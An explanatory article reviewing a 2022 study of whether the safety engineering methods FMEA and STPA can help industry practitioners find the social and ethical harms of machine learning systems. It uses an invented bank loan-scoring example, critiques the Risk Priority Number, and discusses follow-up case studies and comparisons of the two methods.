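# "From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm": safety engineering methods for machine learning

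## How FMEA and STPA work

Engineers use the analyses and management practices of safety engineering to foresee and control dangerous situations in technical systems and in the organisations around them. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) asks whether two of these methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), could do similar work for machine learning (ML), where programs learn patterns from data instead of following written rules. The paper focuses on "social and ethical risks", its working term for the adverse effects that an ML system can have on users, society and the environment. Shalaleh Rismani, Renee Shelby, Andrew Smart, Edgar Jatho, Joshua Kroll, AJung Moon and Negar Rostamzadeh, most of them at Google Research, McGill University or the US Naval Postgraduate School, posted the paper in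 October 2022, and it appeared in 2023 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They asked 30 practitioners how people in industry manage these risks today, what gets in their way, and what FMEA and STPA could add.

Rismani and colleagues date safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in the design of equipment and in how people had to use it. The US military introduced FMEA in the 1940s, according to *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022), a paper on electricity grids. Carmakers adopted it in the late 1960s, according to SAE International, an engineering standards body, and analysts have also used it on the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants. STPA is much newer, though NASA, the nuclear industry and aviation have all tried it. Rismani and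 colleagues credit safety engineering with a significant fall in accidents in aerospace and medical devices.

### Failure, hazard, loss and harm

ML researchers use words like "failure", "risk" and "harm" loosely, and Rismani and colleagues found no agreed definitions. Safety engineers use such terms more strictly. A failure happens when a part or a step does not do what it is supposed to do. A loss is an outcome that some stakeholder finds unacceptable. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list pollution, leaked information and a damaged reputation as well as death and injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the engineers cannot control.

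The usual term in ML ethics is "harm", which means damage to people or society. An analyst can list any harm as a loss, and can also list things that few people would call harms, such as a drop in a bank's profits.

### FMEA on an invented example

In this invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants on how likely they are to repay, and a clerk decides after looking at the score and the applicant's file. Rismani and colleagues describe FMEA in seven steps. All the ratings below are also invented.

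1. List the functions. The model should give each applicant a score that reflects the chance of repayment, and the score should reach the clerk's screen while the applicant is still at the desk.
2. Find the failure modes, the particular ways in which a function can go wrong. The model scores applicants with short credit histories too low. Or the score arrives late.
3. Describe the effect and rate its severity from 1 to 10. People who would have repaid go without a loan: 8. Clerk and applicant sit and wait, and some applicants have to come back another day: 4.
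4. Find the cause and rate how likely it is to occur. The training data contain too few people with short histories, though such applicants are also rare at this bank: 3. The server slows down at lunchtime: 6.
5. List the controls and rate detection, where 10 means that the bank would hardly ever notice. A monthly report compares approvals by length of credit history: 4. Nobody logs response times, so managers hear of delays only when a clerk complains: 7.
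6. Multiply the three ratings to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN). The short-history fault gets 8 × 3 × 4 = 96. The delay gets 4 × 6 × 7 = 168.
7. Recommend actions, highest RPN first. The bank buys a faster server and then, if there is money left, collects better data on people with short histories.

So the lesser harm ranks first, and by a wide margin.

### What is wrong with the multiplication

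The ratings are ordinal, so they rank outcomes without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but the multiplication treats it as exactly twice as bad, which nothing in the scale justifies. If each step up the scale instead doubles the damage, an 8 is sixteen times as bad as a 4, and the short-history fault scores higher than the delay, by 192 to 42 (16 × 3 × 4 against 1 × 6 × 7). The ratings are consistent with both interpretations. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that multiplication is formally undefined on such scales. The paper adds that FMEA's severity scale combines four different kinds of effect, from annoyance to the failure of a safety function, in a single set of numbers.

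The products are also unevenly spaced. Raising one rating from 9 to 10 adds 100 points when the other two are 10, but raising one from 1 to 2 adds only one point when the other two are 1. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out that no combination gives a number from 901 to 999. The same paper warns that the RPN measures priority, not risk, but that doesn't resolve the problem at the bank, where the priorities were wrong.

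Detection fits ML awkwardly for a separate reason, which is that a fault can harm people before anyone detects it. In a factory, catching a fault usually means removing the part before a customer gets it. The bank's monthly report shows the pattern only after a month of refusals, so a good detection rating doesn't help the people already turned away.

Analysts who know the limits of the RPN still use it. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, scored 44 failure modes in proton therapy, a cancer treatment, to compare three ways of checking a patient's treatment plan. They discuss the limits of the arithmetic in an appendix, and they present their percentages as comparisons against a common baseline, not as estimates of clinical risk. That use seems defensible because the same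 experts apply the same scales to the same list, with and without a given check. A bank that uses the RPN to choose between fixing a slow server and fixing unfair refusals relies on it much more heavily, because it is comparing two different failures.

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with "action priority" (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The new table assigns a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

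Judging by their own explanation, they dropped the RPN only partly because of the ordinal scales. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a set of slides from the American body, objected that the RPN weights the three factors equally and does not distinguish between combinations that give the same product, such as 80. The argument about ordinal numbers appears in Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, which also gives an example of two faults that both score 240, one that can kill the customer (10, 8, 3) and a minor annoyance that nobody catches before shipping (3, 8, 10). The two objections overlap, because multiplying the ratings weights them equally, which the scales do not justify. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), has since introduced the action priority method as well.

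It is less clear whether the reform would help the bank's applicants. The older practice already required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, but that rule would not have covered the loan refusals, which were rated 8. The new table also gives lower priority to faults that seldom occur. In a worked example in Quality Digest, a fault with severity 7, occurrence 2 or 3 and detection 2 is low priority, and the short-history fault's ratings (8, 3, 4) are close to those.

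Rismani and colleagues teach the older version with the RPN, and their preprint has a slip in it. They describe the detection scale there as running from least to most likely to be detected. But a higher RPN is supposed to mean a higher risk, and on that scale a fault that the bank would almost certainly catch pushes the RPN up. In their follow-up on text-to-image models, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, have it the other way round, from most to least likely, as the formula requires and as the carmakers' tables have it. Anyone who followed the preprint to the letter would turn the bank's 4 into a 7 and its 7 into a 4:

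| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection (10 = hardest to detect) | RPN | Detection (10 = easiest to detect) | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short histories get too low a score | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 | 7 | 168 |
| Score arrives late | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 | 4 | 96 |

The ranking flips. The wrong scale happens to put the more severe harm first, but only because the bank is better at noticing that harm.

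### STPA on the same bank

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the engineer Nancy Leveson's model of how accidents happen. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events that can be prevented by breaking any one link. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts, and fragments hit someone. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines constantly direct one another, and an accident happens when this direction does not keep the system within safe limits. STPA is a procedure for applying STAMP's assumptions about causes, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets it out in four steps.

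Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. At the invented bank, one loss is that someone who would have repaid a loan goes without the credit they needed. Another is that the bank lends money and isn't repaid. Analysts then draw the system boundary, which Leveson and Thomas advise placing around whatever the designers have some control over. The model, the clerks and the lending rules are inside it, and other lenders are outside. A hazard must be a state of the system inside this boundary, such as an application from someone who can repay being marked "refuse". This may not lead to a loss, because another bank may approve the loan the same day, but it will if there is no other lender and the applicant's rent is due. "The model is biased" is not a suitable hazard because it names one component as the cause before anyone has looked for others.

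The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. In the bank's diagram, a credit committee is at the top. It sets the lending policy and the cut-off score, and it receives monthly figures on approvals and unpaid loans. The clerk is below the committee, applies the policy, and can override the scoring system. The scoring system is below the clerk. It marks each application "approve" or "refuse" and sends the score to the clerk's screen. The applications are at the bottom. Downward arrows represent commands, which are not assumed to be obeyed, and upward arrows represent feedback.

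Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. Here, it shows that the committee sees unpaid loans in its figures, but no information comes back about the people the bank refused, so neither the committee nor the clerk ever learns that a refusal was a mistake.

In the third step the analysts take each control action and look for the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard, which makes it an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas give four ways for this to happen. For the clerk's power to override the score, they could look like this:

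- The clerk does not override a low score, although the file shows a steady income and the score is low only because the credit history is short.
- The clerk overrides a sound, high score and refuses someone who can repay.
- The clerk overrides a mistaken refusal too late, when the letter has already gone out and the applicant has given up.
- The override stops too soon or lasts too long. This applies only to actions that have a duration, and a single click has none. If an override had to stay in force until final approval, though, it could lapse a day early and the "refuse" mark would return.

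These descriptions depend mostly on the circumstances. A clerk is usually right to leave a low score alone.

The last step is to explain why an unsafe control action might happen. This explanation is called a loss scenario. For the first item on the list, suppose the clerk's screen shows only a number. A score of 31 could mean five missed payments or a credit history four months long. The clerk, who has mostly seen the first kind, assumes every low score reflects missed payments and lets it stand. The clerk never learns what happens to refused applicants, so nothing corrects this belief. The applicant has no other lender to go to, so the loss occurs. Analysts can also use the scenario to find remedies. Here, the screen should show how much history lies behind a score, and the bank should find out what happened to a sample of the people it refused.

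### Parts and interactions

In FMEA, analysts divide a system into parts or steps, list how each can fail, and rank the failures. The method can cover more than hardware. In the proton therapy analysis, 33 of the 44 failure modes involved people, procedures, communication or the way staff and machines work together. But each failure mode is still a single step going wrong. Leveson and Thomas argue that this approach works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if feedback loops do not matter. Those conditions do not hold if the bank retrains its model on its own loans, because people it refused leave no repayment record, and the next version of the model learns just as little about them.

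STPA examines interactions between components, so it can find a hazard even when no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software used signals from sensors in the legs to decide when to shut down the descent engines. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, as such sensors do, but the software requirements did not account for this. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, even though every component had met its specification. The loan scenario can work in the same way. The scores may be right on average for people with short histories and arrive on time, and the clerk may follow the policy exactly. An FMEA that examines the model and the clerk separately could then find no failures, while people who can repay still go without loans.

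Leveson and Thomas go further. They report that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, with less time and money. But STPA is their own method, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it, so the claim needs outside support.

STPA does not estimate probabilities. It is a worst-case method by design, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even when a safeguard exists and trouble looks very unlikely. Analysts can rank the results by the losses they lead to. But if the bank found twenty ways to refuse the same creditworthy applicant, STPA would not distinguish one that happens every week from one that happens once in ten years.

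## What the practitioners do now, and why structure appealed to them

Between June and August 2022, Shalaleh Rismani described FMEA and STPA to 30 people who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of ML systems at six companies, and asked what they thought. Rismani and colleagues excluded people from universities, government and non-profits because they wanted to know whether industry would adopt the methods. Eleven participants were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers who review other teams' projects, eight were managers and two were engineers. All had held their current role for at least a year and had assessed several systems, including classifiers, recommendation systems and large models that generate text or images.

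Most interviews took about an hour. In the first half, participants explained how they define, assess and reduce these risks, and what makes the work hard. In the second half, Rismani introduced one method in about five minutes, discussed it for ten, and then did the same with the other, alternating the order between interviews. The introductions used examples from outside ML, a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then described how they would apply each method to an ML system they had assessed. Two interviews ran short, one covering only FMEA and the other only STPA, so the study has 29 reactions to each method.

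Four of the authors drew up the first list of candidates from their own networks and from publications and conference talks, and Rismani asked every participant to suggest others. This is a reasonable way to recruit from a small occupation, but it favours people who are well connected, and probably those who already think companies should do more of this work. Four of the six companies were large multinationals, and most participants lived in North America. Four of the seven authors list Google as an affiliation. The paper does not name the companies or give the number of participants from each, so one company's habits could account for much of what follows. Only two participants were engineers, so there is little evidence about the people on product teams who might have to fill in an FMEA worksheet.

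The authors used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers tag transcript passages with short labels, called codes, and build broader themes from them. They treat the themes as their own interpretations of the transcripts. *Role of Augmented Reality in Tertiary Care*, a medical study that applied the same method to 14 interviews, describes themes as something researchers generate by working through the data, using their own subjectivity as a tool. Rismani coded all 30 interviews, and three colleagues also coded 15 of them between them. (The preprint also states that two researchers coded every interview, which doesn't match that count.) The paper mostly reports findings as the views of "many" or "some" participants, so a reader can't tell whether eight people held a view or 25 did.

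### How the companies look for harm

Participants defined social and ethical risk in three ways. The main definition was harm to users and society, though some meant users in general and others meant historically marginalised groups. Some defined risk as a breach of their company's published AI principles. A product manager called these principles a "jumping off point" but found them too abstract to show which affected people to put first. A smaller number defined risk as a human rights violation, a definition that many others found useful for systems used across cultures. When the invented bank refuses people with short credit histories, it clearly harms them. It may also breach a fairness principle, depending on its wording, but few people would call the refusals a human rights violation.

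The participants all wanted clear definitions. One product manager noticed that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure, so colleagues can misunderstand each other when they discuss the same system. But many participants saw some value in loose definitions, because strict ones might exclude the harms of a technology that nobody has used yet.

The practitioners usually begin an assessment by mapping harms. They read about related technologies, imagine best and worst cases, brainstorm, or work through an internal company list of questions. Some use formal human rights or impact assessments. Many also want to involve the affected communities, and do so when they have the resources.

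Engineers and computer scientists also test the model. They start with routine accuracy checks, as they would for any software, and then add tests for social risks. For example, they compare results between groups of people, change one attribute in the input to see whether the output changes, or try to provoke bad behaviour. An engineer described these added tests as "bespoke for every project". The added tests miss slow and diffuse harms, and after launch the companies depend largely on users, journalists and outside auditors to report problems.

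A third kind of assessment examines the developers instead of the model. Managers and ethicists read a team's documentation, question its methods and recommend changes. One ethicist tried to judge the intentions of teams and predict their impacts, but participants did not explain in any detail how they reach such judgements.

Participants at four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes, but they still combined and adapted methods from one project to the next. Once they had found a risk, engineers tended to suggest new training data or filters, while ethicists and designers preferred changes to the interface, policies or user education. No clear rule determined which fixes came first, and some would take months or years. In practice, the choice depended on the product team's priorities and resources. FMEA's ranking is meant to guide this decision, although the RPN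 is a poor basis for it.

### Four obstacles

The people who find a risk often cannot fix it. Companies reward product teams for launches and research teams for publications, and an AI ethics analyst found it hard to get product teams to reduce risks "because they just want to launch the product". Responsibility was often unclear too. A product manager wondered whether the researchers or the managers of the products should check that a dataset used to test several products was representative. Some teams set their own standards of fairness without guidance, and a programme manager said they worry about being liable if they are wrong.

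Participants also lacked time and data. One said they had a month to build a dataset for provoking a model into bad behaviour, which meant thinking of every keyword that might go wrong. A research scientist pointed out that reducing risks to particular social groups requires data on who belongs to those groups, and such data are often hard to collect.

The third obstacle was the narrow range of people doing the assessment. "We have inherent blind spots on the team," said the ethics analyst, who worried about imposing an American view on products used elsewhere. A product manager said the right experts are rarely on the team, so someone has to find them, brief them and get their help with the brainstorming.

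The last problem was uncertainty, which affects both methods. A research scientist said of serious future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely", but FMEA users must still assign an occurrence rating. Another found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire ML system, which is roughly what STPA's second step requires. A supporter of STPA could reply that this difficulty is a reason to use it, since people won't write down the model until a procedure requires it.

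Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) heard similar complaints in the closest earlier study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. They interviewed eight people, including a safety lead at a self-driving car company and three consultants. All eight thought it important to consider hazards, but they described weak incentives, tight budgets and narrow teams. One said that colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The researchers also heard that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can later blame them for having known. They approached 37 people to get the eight interviews, and suspected that worries about liability discouraged some from taking part.

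Since 2022, companies have made this work more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, researchers mostly found improvised efforts by individual enthusiasts, but since about 2023 they have found dedicated jobs, established fairness tests and teams that consider bias while still defining the problem. Good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets.

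The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 reported that the people doing it lacked expertise or training. Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) likewise described workplaces that favour speed and measurable performance over ethical reflection. So the complaints Rismani heard were probably not limited to the authors' acquaintances. But 106 of the reviewed papers relied mainly on interviews, only two included controlled experiments, and few studied generative AI. Deng and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say whether the findings hold for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

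### The case for structure

When people brainstorm about harm, what they find depends on who is in the meeting, and they can't tell when they have finished. FMEA and STPA give them a list of functions or control actions to work through instead. A tired team can still skip an entry, but someone else can see that it is missing.

Participants strongly agreed that such a structure would be valuable. A research scientist said it was useful to define failure modes and their causes explicitly, as FMEA does, and that nobody had formalised this well for ML before. The ethics analyst thought STPA offered "a really sound structure". A few people said FMEA resembled exercises they already did, which makes it easier to adopt but means it adds less.

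Many practitioners wanted to use the methods earlier in development than they can now assess a system. Rismani and colleagues argue that people often recognise the harms of ML only after they have happened, when they are harder and more expensive to correct. They also connect the methods to accountability, because arguments about blame often depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, object to the excuse that a problem was an "unintended consequence". The phrase means only that nobody anticipated the problem, and they argue that people could often have anticipated it through systematic analysis.

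Structure can also connect a general worry to a particular decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, describes developers who were openly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy variable, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted to know, was hiding it. They needed a reason to examine that variable. One research scientist in the interviews suggested treating STPA's unsafe control actions as "design choices", so that developers could turn them into requirements before building anything.

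Hong and colleagues show how this might work with a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used a language model to help with a modified STPA, and added a dashboard so that staff could monitor the chatbot. When they checked the dashboard for unsafe control actions, they realised that nothing in their design ensured that anyone would look at it regularly, or would keep looking after too many alerts. This is a convincing example of an easy correction made at the design stage. But they chose the example to argue for the method, and no second team designed the same chatbot without it.

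STPA also appealed to practitioners because it begins with the people who could lose something. Tests of a model begin with its outputs, so someone has to work out afterwards whom a bad output would hurt. "I like the idea of starting with the negative outcomes," a product manager said. A research scientist valued STPA for revealing several places to intervene. At the invented bank, these include the committee's cut-off score and the clerk's screen.

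The methods could therefore help with some of the four obstacles. A control structure of the company's own development process would have to show who checks the shared test dataset, or that nobody does. But neither method gives teams the time or data they lack, and a team with blind spots can complete every step and still overlook the same people.

Liking a method after a five-minute introduction is also weak evidence that it works. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, and none carried out an analysis. Politeness may have played a part. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Rismani did not invent FMEA or STPA, but had already proposed an FMEA-based analysis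 of "social failure modes" with Moon in 2021. The effect was probably smaller here, because the participants were professionals talking to a peer and they criticised both methods freely.

### Going through the steps

Participants' reactions became more mixed when they imagined applying each step. They saw value in listing functions, the first step of FMEA, and suggested two ways to do it. One was to divide a product by its uses, as a manager did with an app for logging food. The other was to go through the stages of development, from collecting and labelling data to training, evaluation and deployment.

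Dividing the model itself was much harder. Engineers can often identify the code that performs a function in ordinary software and ask how it might fail, but in a large model the same internal numbers contribute to many behaviours. A research scientist said that "the boundaries are not there anymore". The bank avoids this difficulty because its model only scores applicants.

Participants could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes. They were much less sure they could name them all, partly because the technology was new and partly because many social harms come from complicated failures that are hard to identify precisely.

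At the next step, they asked whose harm they should be rating. A refusal with a severity of 8 for applicants might be a 2 for the bank, which loses only a little interest. Using the bank's rating would lower the RPN from 96 to 24. FMEA has no rule for choosing between these ratings, and participants wanted guidance on how far to protect the company's interests versus those of users or society. They found looking for causes and controls useful, but noted that researchers are still working out how to find either for social harms. Rismani and colleagues report no reactions to multiplying the ratings.

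Participants liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses, though social scientists and ethicists wanted a deeper analysis of values and guidance on which ones should count. Participants thought the control structure could model either the company's internal processes or people's interactions with the product. Some doubted that they could draw a meaningful boundary, and asked how a control diagram would represent ecological harm. One manager saw the boundary as an advantage because it would keep the list of possible problems from growing forever. The manager also liked the "quadrant logic" of the four kinds of unsafe control action.

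Participants expected to have trouble deciding when to stop looking for causes in STPA's last step, identifying loss scenarios, but the interviews left too little time for them to comment on it properly. They therefore judged STPA mainly on its earlier steps. They liked the first step for its focus on people and losses, and it is also the closest to the harm mapping they already did.

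## Whether the methods find harms that current practice misses

Supporters of FMEA and STPA expect them to find harms that brainstorming and model tests miss, because the analyst has to consider every function or control action, including the routine ones. A sceptic could reply that filling in many boxes always produces a long list, which may contain nothing important that an hour's discussion would have missed. The 30 interviews don't show who is right, because none of the participants carried out an analysis. But a few researchers have analysed ML systems with these methods, and others have compared the methods on cars, trains and aircraft.

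### Text-to-image tools for artists

In their 2023 follow-up, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image models. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author then did one FMEA and one STPA for each of three scopes, with comments from three co-authors. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

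The first scope was training data preparation, with steps taken from the public documentation of Google's Parti model. The second was a product in which one filter checks the prompt, the model generates images, and another filter checks the images. The third was a filmmaker using that product to draft a storyboard for a client.

| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
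| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the model into a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries in total, but the equal totals mean little because the authors did not try to make the lists complete. The FMEA of the filmmaker's work, for instance, covered only three of its seven steps. The content of the entries is more informative. Although the authors had not adapted either method to look for social harms, 12 of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical implications. The other ten concerned image quality or how well the images matched the prompts.

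Both methods identified a problem with the data preparation step that removes non-English text. In the FMEA, the analyst asked how this step could go wrong, and one answer was that the filter might delete English words that are new or that only particular social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups. A model trained without these words may be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for, and the artists may stop using it. The authors had not seen anyone discuss this problem for text-to-image models.

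The STPA found the same problem using a diagram of who directs whom. In the diagram, a "responsible ML" team sets requirements for a product team, which designs the filters. Designing the non-English filter is a control action, and it is unsafe if the filter removes the new words. Setting the requirements is also a control action. The analyst considered what would happen if it came too late and added an entry that the FMEA doesn't have, in which the filtering requirements reach the product team after it can no longer build them in. This could lead to all three hazards in the analysis, which were low-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity.

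The methods only partly explain that difference. The FMEA worksheet lists a missing requirement as one cause of sensitive data getting through, so the analyst came close. The list of steps came from documentation about filters, and nobody had added "deliver the requirements" to it. If someone had, FMEA would have prompted the analyst to ask how that step could fail, as it did for hospital procedures in the proton therapy analysis. STPA's advantage is that the analyst has to draw the people who give instructions, and so is less likely to leave out the handover.

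It is harder to say whether either finding was new to practitioners. Rismani and colleagues judged novelty by checking the literature and the media, but they note that problems like the late handover may be missing from the literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential. If so, people inside the companies may already know about them. Anyone who has waited for another team's requirements could probably have suggested the late handover in a brainstorm. The deleted words are a better candidate for a discovery, but the study did not test whether any actual filter deletes them. A developer could check by running a filter on a sample of slang.

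The workshops make it even harder to tell what the methods added. The artists had already discussed the harms of these tools, prompted by a published list of harm types, and the analyst used what they said. Some entries may therefore have come more from the artists than from FMEA or STPA. A second team using the same material without a formal method would have helped to separate the artists' contribution from the methods', but the study didn't include one.

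### Drug scores and facial recognition

Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll, who co-wrote the interview study, also worked on a test of STPA in settings where mistakes can harm people's health or deprive them of liberty. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) began with the risk scores that American doctors and pharmacists see when they prescribe or dispense opioids and similar drugs. The scores are meant to flag patients who may misuse the drugs. The paper found that 27 of 51 states, counting the District of Columbia as a state, used an ML-based score.

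Five ML researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert carried out the analysis. They had no access to the scoring system, so they worked from user manuals, legal documents and published research. They listed more than 30 losses, then grouped them into five categories, including death or injury, unequal treatment, and patients being pushed into crime or unsafe treatment.

Their main finding was that states wanted the scores to reduce addictions and overdoses, but the model targets "diversion", the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. A patient who loses a prescription may buy something more dangerous on the street, so a score could reduce diversion and still increase deaths. The team also found that the scores put pressure on doctors. Because the scores of a doctor's patients are added up, a doctor may refuse an effective treatment to protect their own rating.

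Other researchers had already identified the mismatch. Jatho and colleagues argue that STPA revealed it in the first steps of the analysis, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research. But they had drawn on published research about these scores, and a problem is much easier to find quickly once someone has described it.

The paper's second case was police facial recognition. Four ML researchers and the STPA expert identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, mostly by treating the developers' decisions as control actions. For example, if developers never define success in social and ethical terms, investigators may trust a match too much. In one loss scenario, the system picks out someone who looks like the suspect, an unaware witness confirms the match, and the police arrest the wrong person. According to the paper, the analysis produces such scenarios "mechanically",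 without relying on unstructured reflection.

Other parts of the paper make the process sound less mechanical. The paper warns that teams can spend a lot of time moving between levels of detail and struggle to decide what counts as a controller. It also says that the results depend on the team's experts much more than in a conventional safety analysis, and that the sociologist's contribution helped with both cases. This weakens one argument for using a structured method, that the findings of a brainstorm depend too much on who attends.

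The results were compared only with already known problems. An earlier version of the drug-score study, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), describes existing approaches to these risks as "of unknown effectiveness". STPA's effectiveness is also unknown here, because no other team analysed the same systems in a different way. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which introduces a guideline called PHASE for using STPA on AI, also relies on case studies.

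### When a language model fills in the list

Hong and colleagues' analysis of a hiking-trail chatbot raises the opposite worry, that a method can find too much. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for much of the writing. It helped them list 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and trail management organisations, and 145 losses. It then generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars and, with a person supervising, merged them into 50.

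Someone still has to decide which of the 50 hazards matter. The model suggested 10 to 15 possible controls for each, or at least 500 in all. The authors pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not pursue one they cite as a hazard they would not have anticipated, that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions. This did no harm, because they were illustrating the method. But a company with a real product could make the same choice, and STPA would give it only limited help in choosing, because it does not estimate probabilities.

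Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. STPA's lists grow fast even without a language model. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with 20 control actions. If each can be unsafe in four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions, and if each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, there are 320 scenarios. Generating these with a language model takes little effort, but an engineer then has to read them.

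Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to analyse an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. In two earlier tests with older models, about half or fewer of the outputs were correct.

The 98% success rate for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those instead of the brakes. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The judges marked all 22 correct and useful, although answers that did not pertain to the system were defined as incorrect. Counting them as errors would reduce the rate to 54%. The handbook is also public, so the example may have been in the model's training data.

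Newer tools make it harder for a model to skip entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that creates an empty slot for every way each control action could be unsafe. The model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also draws the control structure, and any control action missing from that diagram gets no slot. The paper warns that tools without such safeguards produce citations to safety standards that do not exist and requirements too vague to test.

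The sorting seems harder to hand over to a model. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that professional engineers had done for carmakers. The engineers rate how severe a hazardous event is, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it, and a fixed table converts the ratings into a safety level. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk. They did much worse at reproducing the chain of events behind the hazard, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1. Their best score on the safety level was 0.261, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally and where 1 is perfect.

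Some of the mistakes would have removed hazards from the list. On average, the models put 15% of the cases that engineers had given a safety level into the category that needs no special safety measures. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41%. These cases all involved one kind of fault, a car driving forward when it shouldn't, and the method was not STPA. Still, the models had a standard, a fixed table and worked examples to go by, and a team sorting a chatbot's social harms usually has none of these.

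### Direct comparisons

Testing whether FMEA or STPA is better than ordinary practice would require comparing them on the same system. The study closest to a proper experiment involved no ML. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each: FMEA, STPA or fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes.

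The students found the most safety requirements with STPA, averaging 44% of all the requirements found, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees. STPA also covered more kinds of requirement, but it took 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. This contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA needs less time, at least for beginners. The students still found slightly more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA.

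The recall figures deserve some suspicion because they add up to exactly 1 before rounding. If two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the sum would be higher. So either no two methods found the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the figures only compare how many requirements each method listed. The experiment also produced only three group reports per method, and nobody checked which requirements mattered most.

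Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) did check for overlap in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, which the interview study cites. One author applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system after another had applied STPA to it. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were on both lists, making 30 different hazards in all. About 70% of the hazards on each list were in the most serious categories, and the authors estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

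Contrary to the pattern Leveson and Thomas report, STPA missed eight hazards that FMEA caught, while FMEA missed nine that STPA caught. This is weak evidence that companies should use both methods, because a different analyst applied each one, and two people using the same method might have disagreed just as much. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA, but compares it with Functional Hazard Analysis rather than FMEA.

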